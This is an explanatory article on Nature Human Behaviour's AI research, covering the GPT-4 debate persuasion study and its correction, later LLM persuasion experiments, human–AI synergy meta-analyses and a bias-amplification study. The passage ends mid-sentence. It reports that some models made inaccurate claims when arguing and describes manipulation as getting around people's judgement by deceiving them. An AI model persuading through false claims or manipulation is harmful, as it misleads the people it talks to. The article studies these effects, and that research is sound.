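# Nature Human Behaviour and its research on AI persuasion and society

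## The journal, its AI papers and how to read their numbers

*Nature Human Behaviour* is a monthly, online-only journal of behavioural science. Springer Nature launched it in January 2017 as part of the Nature Portfolio, the family of journals around *Nature*. It is a hybrid journal, so some articles are free to read because the authors or their funders paid a fee, and the rest need a subscription. Its latest impact factor, for 2025, is 17.5, which is roughly the number of citations a recent article receives in a year. The chief editor is Stavroula Kousta, who previously worked at *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* and *PLOS Biology*, according to the Foundation for Psychocultural Research's profile *Learn more about Stavroula Kousta, editor of Nature Human Behaviour*.

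AI is one of many subjects that *Nature Human Behaviour* covers. The index EconPapers lists the journal's articles for November 2026, which include a study of ticklishness, one of food shopping during the pandemic, and one of assortative mating in Britain and Estonia, as well as a long article on large language models (LLMs) in social science. LLMs, such as the GPT-4 model behind earlier versions of ChatGPT, are AI systems that learn to produce language from large amounts of text.

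### What kinds of article it prints

Most of the studies in the journal are ordinary research articles, which reviewers and editors assess after a team has collected or analysed data and written up the result. *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (2022), a review in the journal, describes a format in which reviewers judge the question, theory and methods before the research starts, and the editors commit to publishing at that point. A dull result then has the same chance of being published as an exciting one. Kousta, Pastrana and Swaminathan (2019) presented the format as a way to reduce publication bias, the habit of publishing positive findings and leaving out null results. An editor said in *Registered reports and preregistrations*, an interview with the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, that the journal has offered Registered Reports since its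 launch.

A Perspective is an essay in which specialists argue for a view. *How large language models can reshape collective intelligence* (Burton, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), for example, discusses how LLMs might help or hurt groups' ability to deliberate, decide and solve problems. The 28-member team, led from Copenhagen and Berlin, also made recommendations, according to the Max Planck Society's *How can we make the best possible use of large language models*, and the paper ends by calling for research on the question. One can cite it for the claim that LLMs could damage collective decisions, and for informed people's reasons for worrying about that. However many experts signed it, the paper is not evidence that LLMs have already damaged collective decisions.

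Editorials give the editors' position. The most disputed one, *Science must respect the dignity and rights of all humans* (August 2022), extended research ethics from the participants in a study to groups that its publication might harm. It also asserted a right to amend, refuse or retract content that undermines a group's dignity or rights. Quillette (2022) objected to extending research ethics in this way, and the blog Why Evolution Is True (2022) found the text well-intentioned but far overdone. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in City Journal's *And Yet It Moves*, called the journal "an enforcer of a political creed". Springer Nature's *Editorial principles and guidance* on such content asks for both freedom from censorship and care to avoid preventable harm.

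### Empathy, scientific writing and companions

The journal's best-known AI papers are about whether GPT-4 can out-argue people, how working with AI affects human judgement, and whether LLMs pass tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. Its other AI papers cover a much wider range of topics.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, had participants describe an emotional experience and then showed them a sympathetic reply. An LLM wrote the replies, but the label named either a human or an AI as the author. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people rated the replies as more empathic and more supportive when the label said a human wrote them. Participants who suspected that AI had helped with a "human" reply also rated it lower. Since the replies under both labels were the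 same kind of LLM text, the difference must come from what people believed about the author.

This does not tell us whether people write better replies than machines do. A January 2026 paper reports in its title that *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. The two results are compatible, because people can like a machine's reply more than a person's and still rate it lower than they would if they thought a person had written it. The label effect has also held up with a newer model. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, a Stanford class project by Zhao (2025), repeated the first of the nine studies with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4. It found a gap at least as large, though its final analysis included only 272 participants.

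A second line of work concerns scientists' own use of LLMs. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, analysed 1,121,912 papers and preprints from January 2020 to September 2024. They did not try to convict any single paper. Instead they measured how often each word occurs in sentences from before ChatGPT, and how often it occurs in sentences that an LLM wrote from an outline of a human paragraph. If P stands for the human pattern of words and Q for the LLM pattern, a month's papers should look like a mixture:

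(1 − α) × P + α × Q

The best-fitting value of α is the estimated share of sentences that an LLM substantially modified. By September 2024, it had reached 22.5% for computer science abstracts and 8.9% for 15 Nature Portfolio journals, including *Nature Human Behaviour*. The method also gave 2.4% and 3.4% for November 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared, so a few points of every estimate are probably false positives. The team also read 200 computer science papers from February 2024 by hand and found that only two disclosed LLM help with the writing.

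These figures are now badly out of date. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated that LLMs had helped write 89% of biomedical papers by December 2025. Part of the gap between 22.5% and 89% reflects fifteen months of growth and a different field, but much of it arises because Liang and colleagues counted sentences, while Holzwarth and colleagues counted any paper in which an LLM had touched some part of the main text. A long paper has many places where that could happen. In random 255-word passages from Methods sections, their estimate for the same month was only 32%.

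Holzwarth and colleagues use a method that needs no assumptions about how LLMs write. For example, the word "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. If LLMs put "these" into every abstract they touched, they touched (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 25%, of the abstracts. They surely do not use the word every time, so 25% is a minimum. Searching for any of a large set of such marker words raises the minimum to 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers. Results from mixture models like the one above depend on which LLM and which prompts produced the comparison text, and Holzwarth and colleagues point to two such studies that got 35% and 18% from the same set of abstracts. The weakness of their own method is the predicted 33%, because people who read a lot of LLM prose may start to write like it or deliberately avoid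 doing so, and either would shift human usage away from the earlier trend.

The 2026 issues continue in this direction, with papers on LLMs in consumer complaints (April) and on shrinking linguistic diversity (October). The October issue also has a study of AI companions and well-being. Zhao, a co-author, said the team had earlier found a negative relationship between using companions on the chatbot platform Character.AI and users' well-being, and added that the data were survey correlations. The relationship may exist because unhappy people seek out companions more.

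### Odds, intervals and effect sizes

The numbers in this part are invented unless a source stands next to them.

Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who do not. If 30 of 100 people change their minds after reading a leaflet, the odds are 30/70, or 0.43. If 44 of another 100 change their minds after talking to a chatbot, the odds are 44/56, or 0.79. The odds ratio is the second figure divided by the first, 1.83, which a paper may print as "+83%". The share of people who changed their minds rose by 14 percentage points, from 30% to 44%, but "+83%" is easy to misread as 83% more people. The same odds ratio means a smaller rise in percentage points where few people change their minds to begin with, such as from 5% to about 9%. This matters a good deal for the journal's GPT-4 debate experiment, whose main result is given in odds.

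A 95% confidence interval (CI) gives the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. The 95% means that if a team repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For the chatbot above, with 100 people per group, the interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.02 to 3.28. With 1,000 per group and the same shares, it narrows to between 1.53 and 2.20. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, so both results are "statistically significant" in the usual sense, but the first is compatible with anything from almost no effect to a very large one. For a difference between two averages, 0 means no effect. In Zhao's replication, the human label added 0.70 points on a ten-point empathy scale, with an interval from 0.33 to 1.07, which excludes 0.

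A meta-analysis pools many studies, which rarely share a scale, so it needs a common unit. Hedges' g provides one by dividing the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. If people with AI help average 75 on a test, people without it average 70, and the standard deviation is 10, the difference is 0.5 standard deviations. Roughly 69% of the helped group then score above the other group's average, provided the scores follow a bell curve. A negative g would mean that the helped group did worse. Hedges' g also includes a correction for small samples, which would reduce this 0.5 to 0.48 with ten people per group and barely change it with a hundred. Without the correction, the measure is called Cohen's d. Rubin and colleagues' first study found a d of 0.34 for the human label, and Zhao found 0.47.

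To show that one message works better than another, a study has to test the two against each other directly. A common mistake is to infer it from the fact that only one of them differs significantly from a control. In a study where three equally large groups read message A, message B or a neutral text C, message A might beat C by 10 points (CI 2 to 18), which is significant, and message B might beat C by 7 points (CI −1 to 15), which is not. The difference between A and B is then 3 points, with an interval from about −5 to 11, so the data do not show that A is better.

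In Zhao's replication, the human label significantly raised ratings for shared feeling and for care, but its effect on understanding fell short of significance (p = 0.078, where the usual cut-off is 0.05). Those results alone don't show that the label matters less for understanding. The same caution applies when comparing two studies. Rubin and colleagues found that suspecting AI help lowers the ratings of "human" replies. Zhao's smaller study found no significant sign of this, but its interval is wide enough to include a sizeable effect, so it doesn't refute their finding.

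### What preregistration and peer review guarantee

Preregistration means recording a study's hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. It helps protect against researchers trying many outcomes and analyses, then presenting the one that worked as if they had planned it. This protection depends on somebody comparing the plan with the paper. A preregistered study can still have a poor measure or the wrong comparison group. In peer review, a few specialists read the manuscript and raise objections, but they seldom rerun the analysis, and the editors may overrule them.

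An awkward example from the journal is *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024), which argued that preregistration, large samples and open methods make new findings replicate, meaning that others get the same result when they repeat the study. A news story shared on a statistics mailing list reported 86% replicability for 16 findings, against 30% to 70% in some other analyses. Prominent advocates of these practices helped write the paper.

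Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer then compared the paper with its own records and pointed out, in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, that replicability had not been the project's original outcome. They also pointed out that the authors had not preregistered their analyses of replicability, although they had said in the paper that they had. The journal investigated for more than seven months and published the *Retraction Note* (2024) on 24 September. Jessica (2024), a computer scientist who served as a reviewer in the investigation, quotes the note's reasons in the blog post *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. They are misstated hypotheses, the missing preregistration for the claim in the title, "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data", and incomplete reporting.

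According to Jessica, two earlier reviewers had complained that the manuscript gave too little detail about the pilot studies, one of them in a review for this journal, which published it anyway. The journal encourages authors to let it publish the reviewers' comments, the rebuttals and the decision letters, and it released such a file for this paper (Nature Human Behaviour, 2023), so outsiders can look this up. Jessica doubted that such practices can turn weak results into solid science. That seems right, though the case also supports keeping open records, because without the project's public files the critics would have had little to compare the paper with.

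In February 2026 the journal retracted a paper on arrests and terrorism. In July it published a reporting checklist for behavioural research that uses LLMs, written by several dozen researchers, and in October it published an author correction to the GPT-4 debate experiment.

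## Whether GPT-4 persuades better than people

In May 2025 the journal published an experiment in which people debated either GPT-4 or another person. It became known for its finding that GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater 64% of the time when it had a few facts about its opponent. A correction in September 2026 weakened the evidence for the usual interpretation of that figure. By then, larger studies had tested the same question with better models.

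### The debates

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 US adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant filled in a survey about their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. A web platform then assigned each person an opponent, a topic and a side to argue, regardless of their own views. The 30 topics were all US political and social questions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms.

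Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before they learned which side they would argue. They had four minutes to write an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Then they rated the proposition again and guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI.

The experiment varied whether the opponent was a human or GPT-4, whether the opponent saw the six facts, and which of three groups the topic came from, sorted by how strongly people tend to feel about them. Each of the 12 combinations had 50 debates, for a total of 600. Half of the debates needed two human participants and half needed one, so 900 people took part. When GPT-4 had the six facts, the team told it to "astutely use this information" in choosing its arguments. The team also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences per stage, so the human debaters wrote more than it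 did.

To measure persuasion, the team converted each participant's agreement rating, A, into a score that is higher when the participant is closer to the opponent's position. The score is 6 − A for someone arguing in favour and A for someone arguing against. For example, if a participant assigned to defend school uniforms drops from 4 to 3 in agreement, their score rises from 2 to 3, one point closer to the opponent's position.

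The main analysis uses 750 of the 900 people. It includes both people in each of the 150 debates between humans who had no information about each other. In the 150 debates where one human had information about the other, it includes only the person facing the informed opponent, because the informed person had extra information but faced an ordinary opponent. It also includes the one person in each of the 300 debates against GPT-4.

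For each score a from 1 to 4, the regression estimates the odds of finishing above a:

log(odds of finishing above a) = constant for a + effect of the starting score + β

Here β is the effect of the type of opponent, which the model assumes is the same for every a. For the informed GPT-4, compared with an uninformed human, β is about 0.594. This makes e^β about 1.812, which the paper reports as "+81.2%".

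| Opponent | Compared with | Change in odds of a higher final score | 95% CI | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with facts | Human without facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | < 0.01 |
| GPT-4 without facts | Human without facts | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Human with facts | Human without facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 with facts (corrected) | GPT-4 without facts | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% | 0.07 |

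Only the first row is statistically significant. On the ten topics that people feel most strongly about, even the informed GPT-4 had no significant advantage over humans, though the estimate was still +64.2% (CI −14.7% to +216.1%). That interval includes the overall +81.2%, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4's arguments fail on heated subjects. According to an earlier version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), the topic groups also corresponded poorly to how strongly the debaters themselves felt.

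GPT-4 may have had an edge because people argue badly for positions they don't hold. When Salvi and colleagues kept only the opponents whose assigned side matched their own view, GPT-4 with personal information still had a significant advantage, at +122.8%, but the interval was wide, from +6.2% to +367.3%. The time limit is harder to dismiss, because a person who gets six facts about a stranger has to read them, think of an angle and type it out within four minutes. The third row of the table is therefore weak evidence of what human campaigners could do with the same information.

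### Where 64.4% comes from

The figure comes from the odds ratio: 1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644. Suppose two people have the same starting score, and one faces the informed GPT-4 while the other faces a human. Let p be the first person's chance of finishing above some score, and q the second person's. The chance that only the first does so is p(1 − q), and the chance that only the second does so is q(1 − p). Dividing the first chance by the second gives the odds ratio, 1.812 to 1. So among pairs in which only one person finishes above that score, the one who faced GPT-4 does so in 1.812 out of 2.812 cases.

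All the other pairs are ties and are left out, and there can be many of them. If q were 30%, an invented figure, p would be about 44%. GPT-4 would then be ahead in 31% of all pairs and the human in 17%, and the rest would be ties. The 64.4% compares people in different debates, and nobody judged who won a debate, so it isn't the share of debates that GPT-4 won.

In an ordinary linear regression, people who debated the informed GPT-4 moved on average 0.36 points further towards their opponent's position than people who debated an uninformed human (CI 0.12 to 0.60), on a scale whose ends are four points apart. Individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so the difference is roughly 0.3 standard deviations. The 2024 version reports that people moved an average of 0.22 points *away* from their opponent after debates between uninformed humans, and 0.14 points towards their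 opponent after debates with the informed GPT-4. More than half of the gap therefore comes from people in the human debates moving further towards the side they had to defend. Salvi and colleagues attribute this partly to people writing their own arguments before reading the other side's. GPT-4 slightly more than offset that tendency.

### The correction

Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal facts tests whether they helped it. Both the 2024 version and the journal article reported P = 0.04 for this comparison and concluded that the informed GPT-4 "strongly outperforms" the uninformed one, but the calculation used the wrong reference group. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reran it with the right one in *Author Correction* and got P = 0.07. The estimate is sizeable at +48.7%, but its interval includes zero, and according to the corrected article, the comparison is inconclusive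 about whether personalization gave GPT-4 an extra advantage.

With 150 people in each group, the study was too small to tell whether the facts made GPT-4 more persuasive. Only the informed GPT-4 beat humans significantly, but concluding from this that the facts helped would repeat the mistake in the earlier example of messages A and B. P = 0.07 doesn't show that the facts were useless either, since the interval extends up to +127.6%.

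The corrected text still includes the claim that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. Testing that claim requires comparing the two changes, +48.7% for GPT-4 and −15.7% for people. A rough calculation from the published intervals, treating the four groups as independent, gives a P value of about 0.05. The claim may well be right, but "strongly" would overstate the evidence for it too.

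Much of the early commentary concerned GPT-4's use of personal facts about its opponents. In Dolan (2025), *Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”*, Salvi explained that GPT-4 presented a universal basic income to Republicans as a source of growth and innovation, and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality. Choosing arguments to suit the listener may require something like theory of mind. This tailoring could plausibly explain how the facts helped, though software that analysed the debaters' writing found no meaningful difference in style between GPT-4 with those facts and GPT-4 without them.

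A much larger study has since found that personalization does little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 LLMs. They tried three ways of personalizing, some using demographic facts and some using the participant's own explanation of their view. On average, personalization added 0.43 percentage points (CI 0.22 to 0.64) on a 100-point agreement scale, compared with 9.4 points for a typical conversation. Salvi and colleagues' experiment was too small to detect a gain of that size. The larger study is better evidence, although the methods differ and GPT-4 may have made unusually good use of six facts in the smaller one.

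### Does it matter that people know it is an AI?

About three in four of the people who debated GPT-4 recognised it as an AI. Those who debated a human guessed right only 52% of the time, no better than chance. People who believed they faced an AI also moved further towards their opponent's position (+37.4% in odds, CI +3.0% to +83.3%). Either they were more willing to agree with an AI, or a strong argument made them suspect they faced one, and the experiment cannot show which. Most of the informed GPT-4's advantage remained after adjusting for what people believed, at +70.2%.

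Testing the effect of the AI label requires an experiment that assigns it at random. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which an LLM wrote all the replies, but participants believed they were talking either to a chatbot or to another person. They argued back less against the supposed chatbot, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more. Rubin and colleagues found the reverse for empathy, where the AI label made the same text less welcome. However, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found no significant difference between an LLM labelled as an AI and one labelled as a human expert. The topics may explain why this result differs from Tomaino's, whose participants discussed matters like the best time of day to exercise. People may defend a conspiracy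 theory equally hard whether they think they are talking to an AI or a person.

Distrust of a particular AI does make it less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, warned some participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party before it tried to correct their mistaken beliefs about economics. The strongest warning cut the change in belief by 28% (CI 16% to 40%). Participants who saw it wrote more and argued more, which fits Tomaino's explanation.

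### Newer models and stronger opponents

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and humans (g = 0.02, P = 0.53). Two of the 12 comparisons come from the GPT-4 debates. But seven tested single messages instead of conversations, and five of those used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The results also varied a great deal between studies. The average therefore summarizes research up to the spring of 2025, but is weak evidence of how well a current model persuades in a live conversation.

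Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. Chatting with a model raised support for tuition benefits for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the chats had an effect of 13.6 points and the video about 6, although the video figure comes from an earlier study because a technical fault showed participants a blank page. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. This is an unsatisfying test of AI against people because the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds and were not interactive, while the typical chat ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the model. A person chatting with the participants might also have been more persuasive than the video.

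*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes the fairest contest so far. Its human persuaders included ordinary Prolific workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Ordinary workers moved people by 4.7 percentage points more than a neutral chat did, and the debaters by 8.3. AI moved people by 4.6 points more than the debaters did (CI 3.1 to 6.1). Two sessions of coaching, in which debaters could see what the AI would have written in their place, did not significantly improve their results.

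Limiting the AI to human speed and length did close the gap. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues removed that difference, the AI did as well as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, CI −1.7 to +1.6). GPT-4 had worked under a similar limit in the 2025 debates, writing one or two sentences per stage, and without personal facts it was not significantly better than ordinary people. The newer models wrote just as briefly but matched champions whose effect was about twice that of ordinary people. So the models or their instructions have improved. The 2025 experiment also kept GPT-4 from producing a lot of text quickly, which now looks like the main advantage of AI in an argument.

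That advantage seems to be the amount of information. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling models to argue with facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade did. Post-training also helped. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would persuade best, which raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

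A later version of GPT-4o was less accurate when told to use information, with 62% of its claims accurate compared with 78% otherwise. The false claims don't appear to be what persuades people, since a model told to make things up was no more convincing. A likelier explanation for the lower accuracy, which the UK AI Security Institute offers in *How do AI models persuade?*, is that a model making many claims runs out of reliable ones.

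Chen and colleagues' results complicate this account. They used the same information prompt, which helped Claude but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20 points to 11. Across their conversations, citing sources and numbers was not clearly associated with persuasion. The speed limit is stronger evidence that information matters, because the researchers imposed it at random, but it reduced both length and speed, so it doesn't prove that facts in particular cause the persuasion.

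### From opinions to actions

All the results so far are ratings people gave minutes after a conversation. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs can also change what people do. LLMs asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address, and signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

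The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The information prompt, for example, was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. The correlations between the two effects were close to zero (0.05 and 0.18), but they were based on only 15 and 8 conditions, too few to rule out a moderate link. The study also found that opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A debate score like the one in the GPT-4 experiment could miss those existing supporters entirely. In the contest with experts, AI also raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

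### What people made of the result

"AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality," Salvi told Dolan, calling the 64% "a landslide". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had predicted "superhuman persuasion" in October 2023, in a post reproduced in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). "Superhuman" was the wrong word for the 2025 experiment, because GPT-4 had beaten hurried crowd workers, and only when it had the personal facts. It has become a fair description of AI persuasion in experiments with written conversation since the 2026 contest with champion debaters.

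The specialists quoted on publication day in Science Media Centre Spain's *In online debates, GPT-4 can be more persuasive than humans* (2025) mostly accepted the personalization result. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a management scholar, said the study's solid data confirmed a growing concern, and suggested controls on algorithmic persuasion like those on targeted advertising. David Losada, a computer scientist, doubted that a persuader would always know facts like a person's ethnicity or party. Josep Curto, who teaches data science, connected the study to the large-scale influence category in the MIT AI Risk Repository and wanted other models tested.

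OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, a month before the paper came out. But the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September. All of this happened before the correction. Manipulation is also narrower than the persuasion the debates measured. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, defines persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, while manipulation gets around their judgement by deceiving them. By these definitions, GPT-4's short arguments about school uniforms are persuasion, while the false claims in the *Science* study are closer to manipulation.

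There is little evidence about AI persuasion outside experiments. Salvi said there was no sign that AI played a significant role in the 2024 elections, but warned that such influence is hard to trace. Tadepalli, writing in November 2026, still found no evidence of AI persuasion in real-world settings and suggested that AIs "can't make you listen". Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar conclusion but qualifies it with "probably". Every participant in these experiments was paid to stay and read. A campaign has to find people willing to argue politics with a chatbot for ten minutes, and nobody has yet measured how many would.

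## What happens to human judgement when people work with AI

AI can also change people's judgement when nobody is trying to persuade them. *Nature Human Behaviour* has published two widely cited papers on people who see an AI's answers while doing a task. One is a meta-analysis of whether a person and an AI do better together than either alone. The other describes experiments in which people picked up an AI's bias. Both are relevant to the common policy of having a human check an AI's decisions.

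### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Human augmentation means that a person with AI help does better than the person alone. Human–AI synergy is a harder test because the pair must do better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

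On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g, CI 0.53 to 0.74), which is augmentation. There was no synergy, because the pairs did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 (CI 0.07 to 0.39). The augmentation figure may be too high, because smaller studies reported larger benefits, a typical sign of publication bias. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such sign for synergy.

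The averages cover very different situations:

| Experiments | Synergy (g) | 95% CI |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks (choosing from fixed options) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks (open-ended work) | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Human better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, and their confidence interval includes zero, so the data don't establish synergy in creative work. Pairs still did significantly better on creation tasks than on decision tasks (P = 0.006).

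The biggest contrast is between the last two rows. Combining humans and AI helped when the human was stronger and hurt when the AI was stronger. In the second case, people still gained a lot from the AI, scoring 0.74 standard deviations above people working alone, but they did worse than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same interface for different tasks and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves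 and when to trust the AI.

A rough calculation supports this, assuming that the person and the AI make their mistakes independently and that the pair gets a case right whenever both are right. With the hotel reviews, exactly one of them would be right in about 48% of cases. To reach 69% overall, people must have sided with the right one in about 60% of those cases, whereas always following the AI would have been correct in 69%. With the birds, people must have chosen correctly in about 86% of such cases, whereas always trusting themselves would have been correct in 61%. Perfect choices would have brought the hotel pairs to 88% overall, so the people did know things that the AI didn't, but they couldn't tell when they did.

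### Feedback, explanations and newer AI

To learn when to trust an AI, people need to find out when it was wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 had any condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback.

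Vaccaro and colleagues found that explaining the AI's answers made no significant difference to synergy. When Berger and colleagues separated the studies by whether people received feedback, those with explanations but no feedback had clearly negative synergy (g = −0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). Studies with both explanations and feedback had an estimate of +0.30, but the interval was wide (−0.18 to +0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Explanations may help mainly when people can learn which ones accompany wrong answers.

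This idea is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. The +0.30 comes from 24 effect sizes, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call their results correlational and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly. Even if feedback does help, many jobs don't provide it. For example, an employer who follows an AI's advice to reject an applicant never learns how that applicant would have performed.

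Another objection to the meta-analysis is its age. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that the pooled experiments mostly used classifiers and predate frontier language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall gain or loss, which could have meant the losses were disappearing.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the original. Augmentation was 0.53, and synergy was still negative at −0.35 (CI −0.52 to −0.18). The difference from the earlier synergy figure of −0.23 is well within the margin of error. The new figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because most researchers still don't test the AI alone, and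 it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. People checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

In the update, pairs did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task (P = 0.031 for synergy). That fits the 2024 argument that AI should do only the parts it is clearly better at. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, so this result could be due to chance.

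Medicine has some of the clearest individual results with LLMs. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which doctors with an LLM scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without one scored 74%. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a more carefully designed trial, in which 70 clinicians and an AI each made their own diagnosis and the AI then wrote a comparison of the two. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion before giving their own and 82% when they saw it afterward, compared with 75% when they used ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the assisted clinicians. The system therefore helped the clinicians, but they still did no better with it than the AI did alone.

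Synergy does appear when software combines the answers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* used a statistical rule to pool separate diagnoses from physicians and LLMs, so no physician had to decide whether to trust the AI. The mixed groups were more accurate than both the physicians and the LLMs.

### How people caught a bias from a network

In all these studies, the human brings an independent judgement to the task. Working with an AI can erode that independence. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. The main one had three steps:

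1. Fifty people saw 100 sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.
2. Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network on those 5,000 answers. On new sets of faces, it answered "more sad" 65% of the time.
3. Fifty new people did the task alone and showed no bias overall (49.9%). They then did 300 more trials, in which they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their *first* answers, given before they saw the network's, went from 51% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61% in the last.

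The third step shows that people had learned to see faces as sadder. They weren't copying the network, because they hadn't yet seen its answer to that set of faces.

The network exaggerated the bias because the labels were noisy. People's answers matched the true average only 63% of the time. Suppose the chance of a "more sad" label is 0.5 + b + s × x, where x is how sad the faces really are (negative for happy ones), b is the bias and s is how closely the labels follow the faces. To match as many labels as possible, a network should answer "more sad" whenever this chance is above 0.5, which happens when x is above −b/s. This cut-off is near zero when s is large, but noisy labels make s small, so even a tiny b makes the network call many happy faces sad.

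Glickman and Sharot tested both extremes of label accuracy. When the labels were correct except for 3% switched to create a bias, the network's bias was also 3 points. When the labels were completely random, with 53% of them "more sad", the network's output was "more sad" every time. No other strategy would have been more accurate, since always choosing the more common label is right 53% of the time. The exaggeration comes from forcing a yes-or-no answer. A network that gave a 53% chance of "more sad" would have passed the bias on without enlarging it.

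When other people took the network's place, the bias did not grow. A second group who studied the first group's answers said "more sad" 55% of the time, not significantly more than the first group, and a third group who saw the second group's answers showed no increase. To separate the effect of the answers from the effect of the AI label, Glickman and Sharot also swapped the labels:

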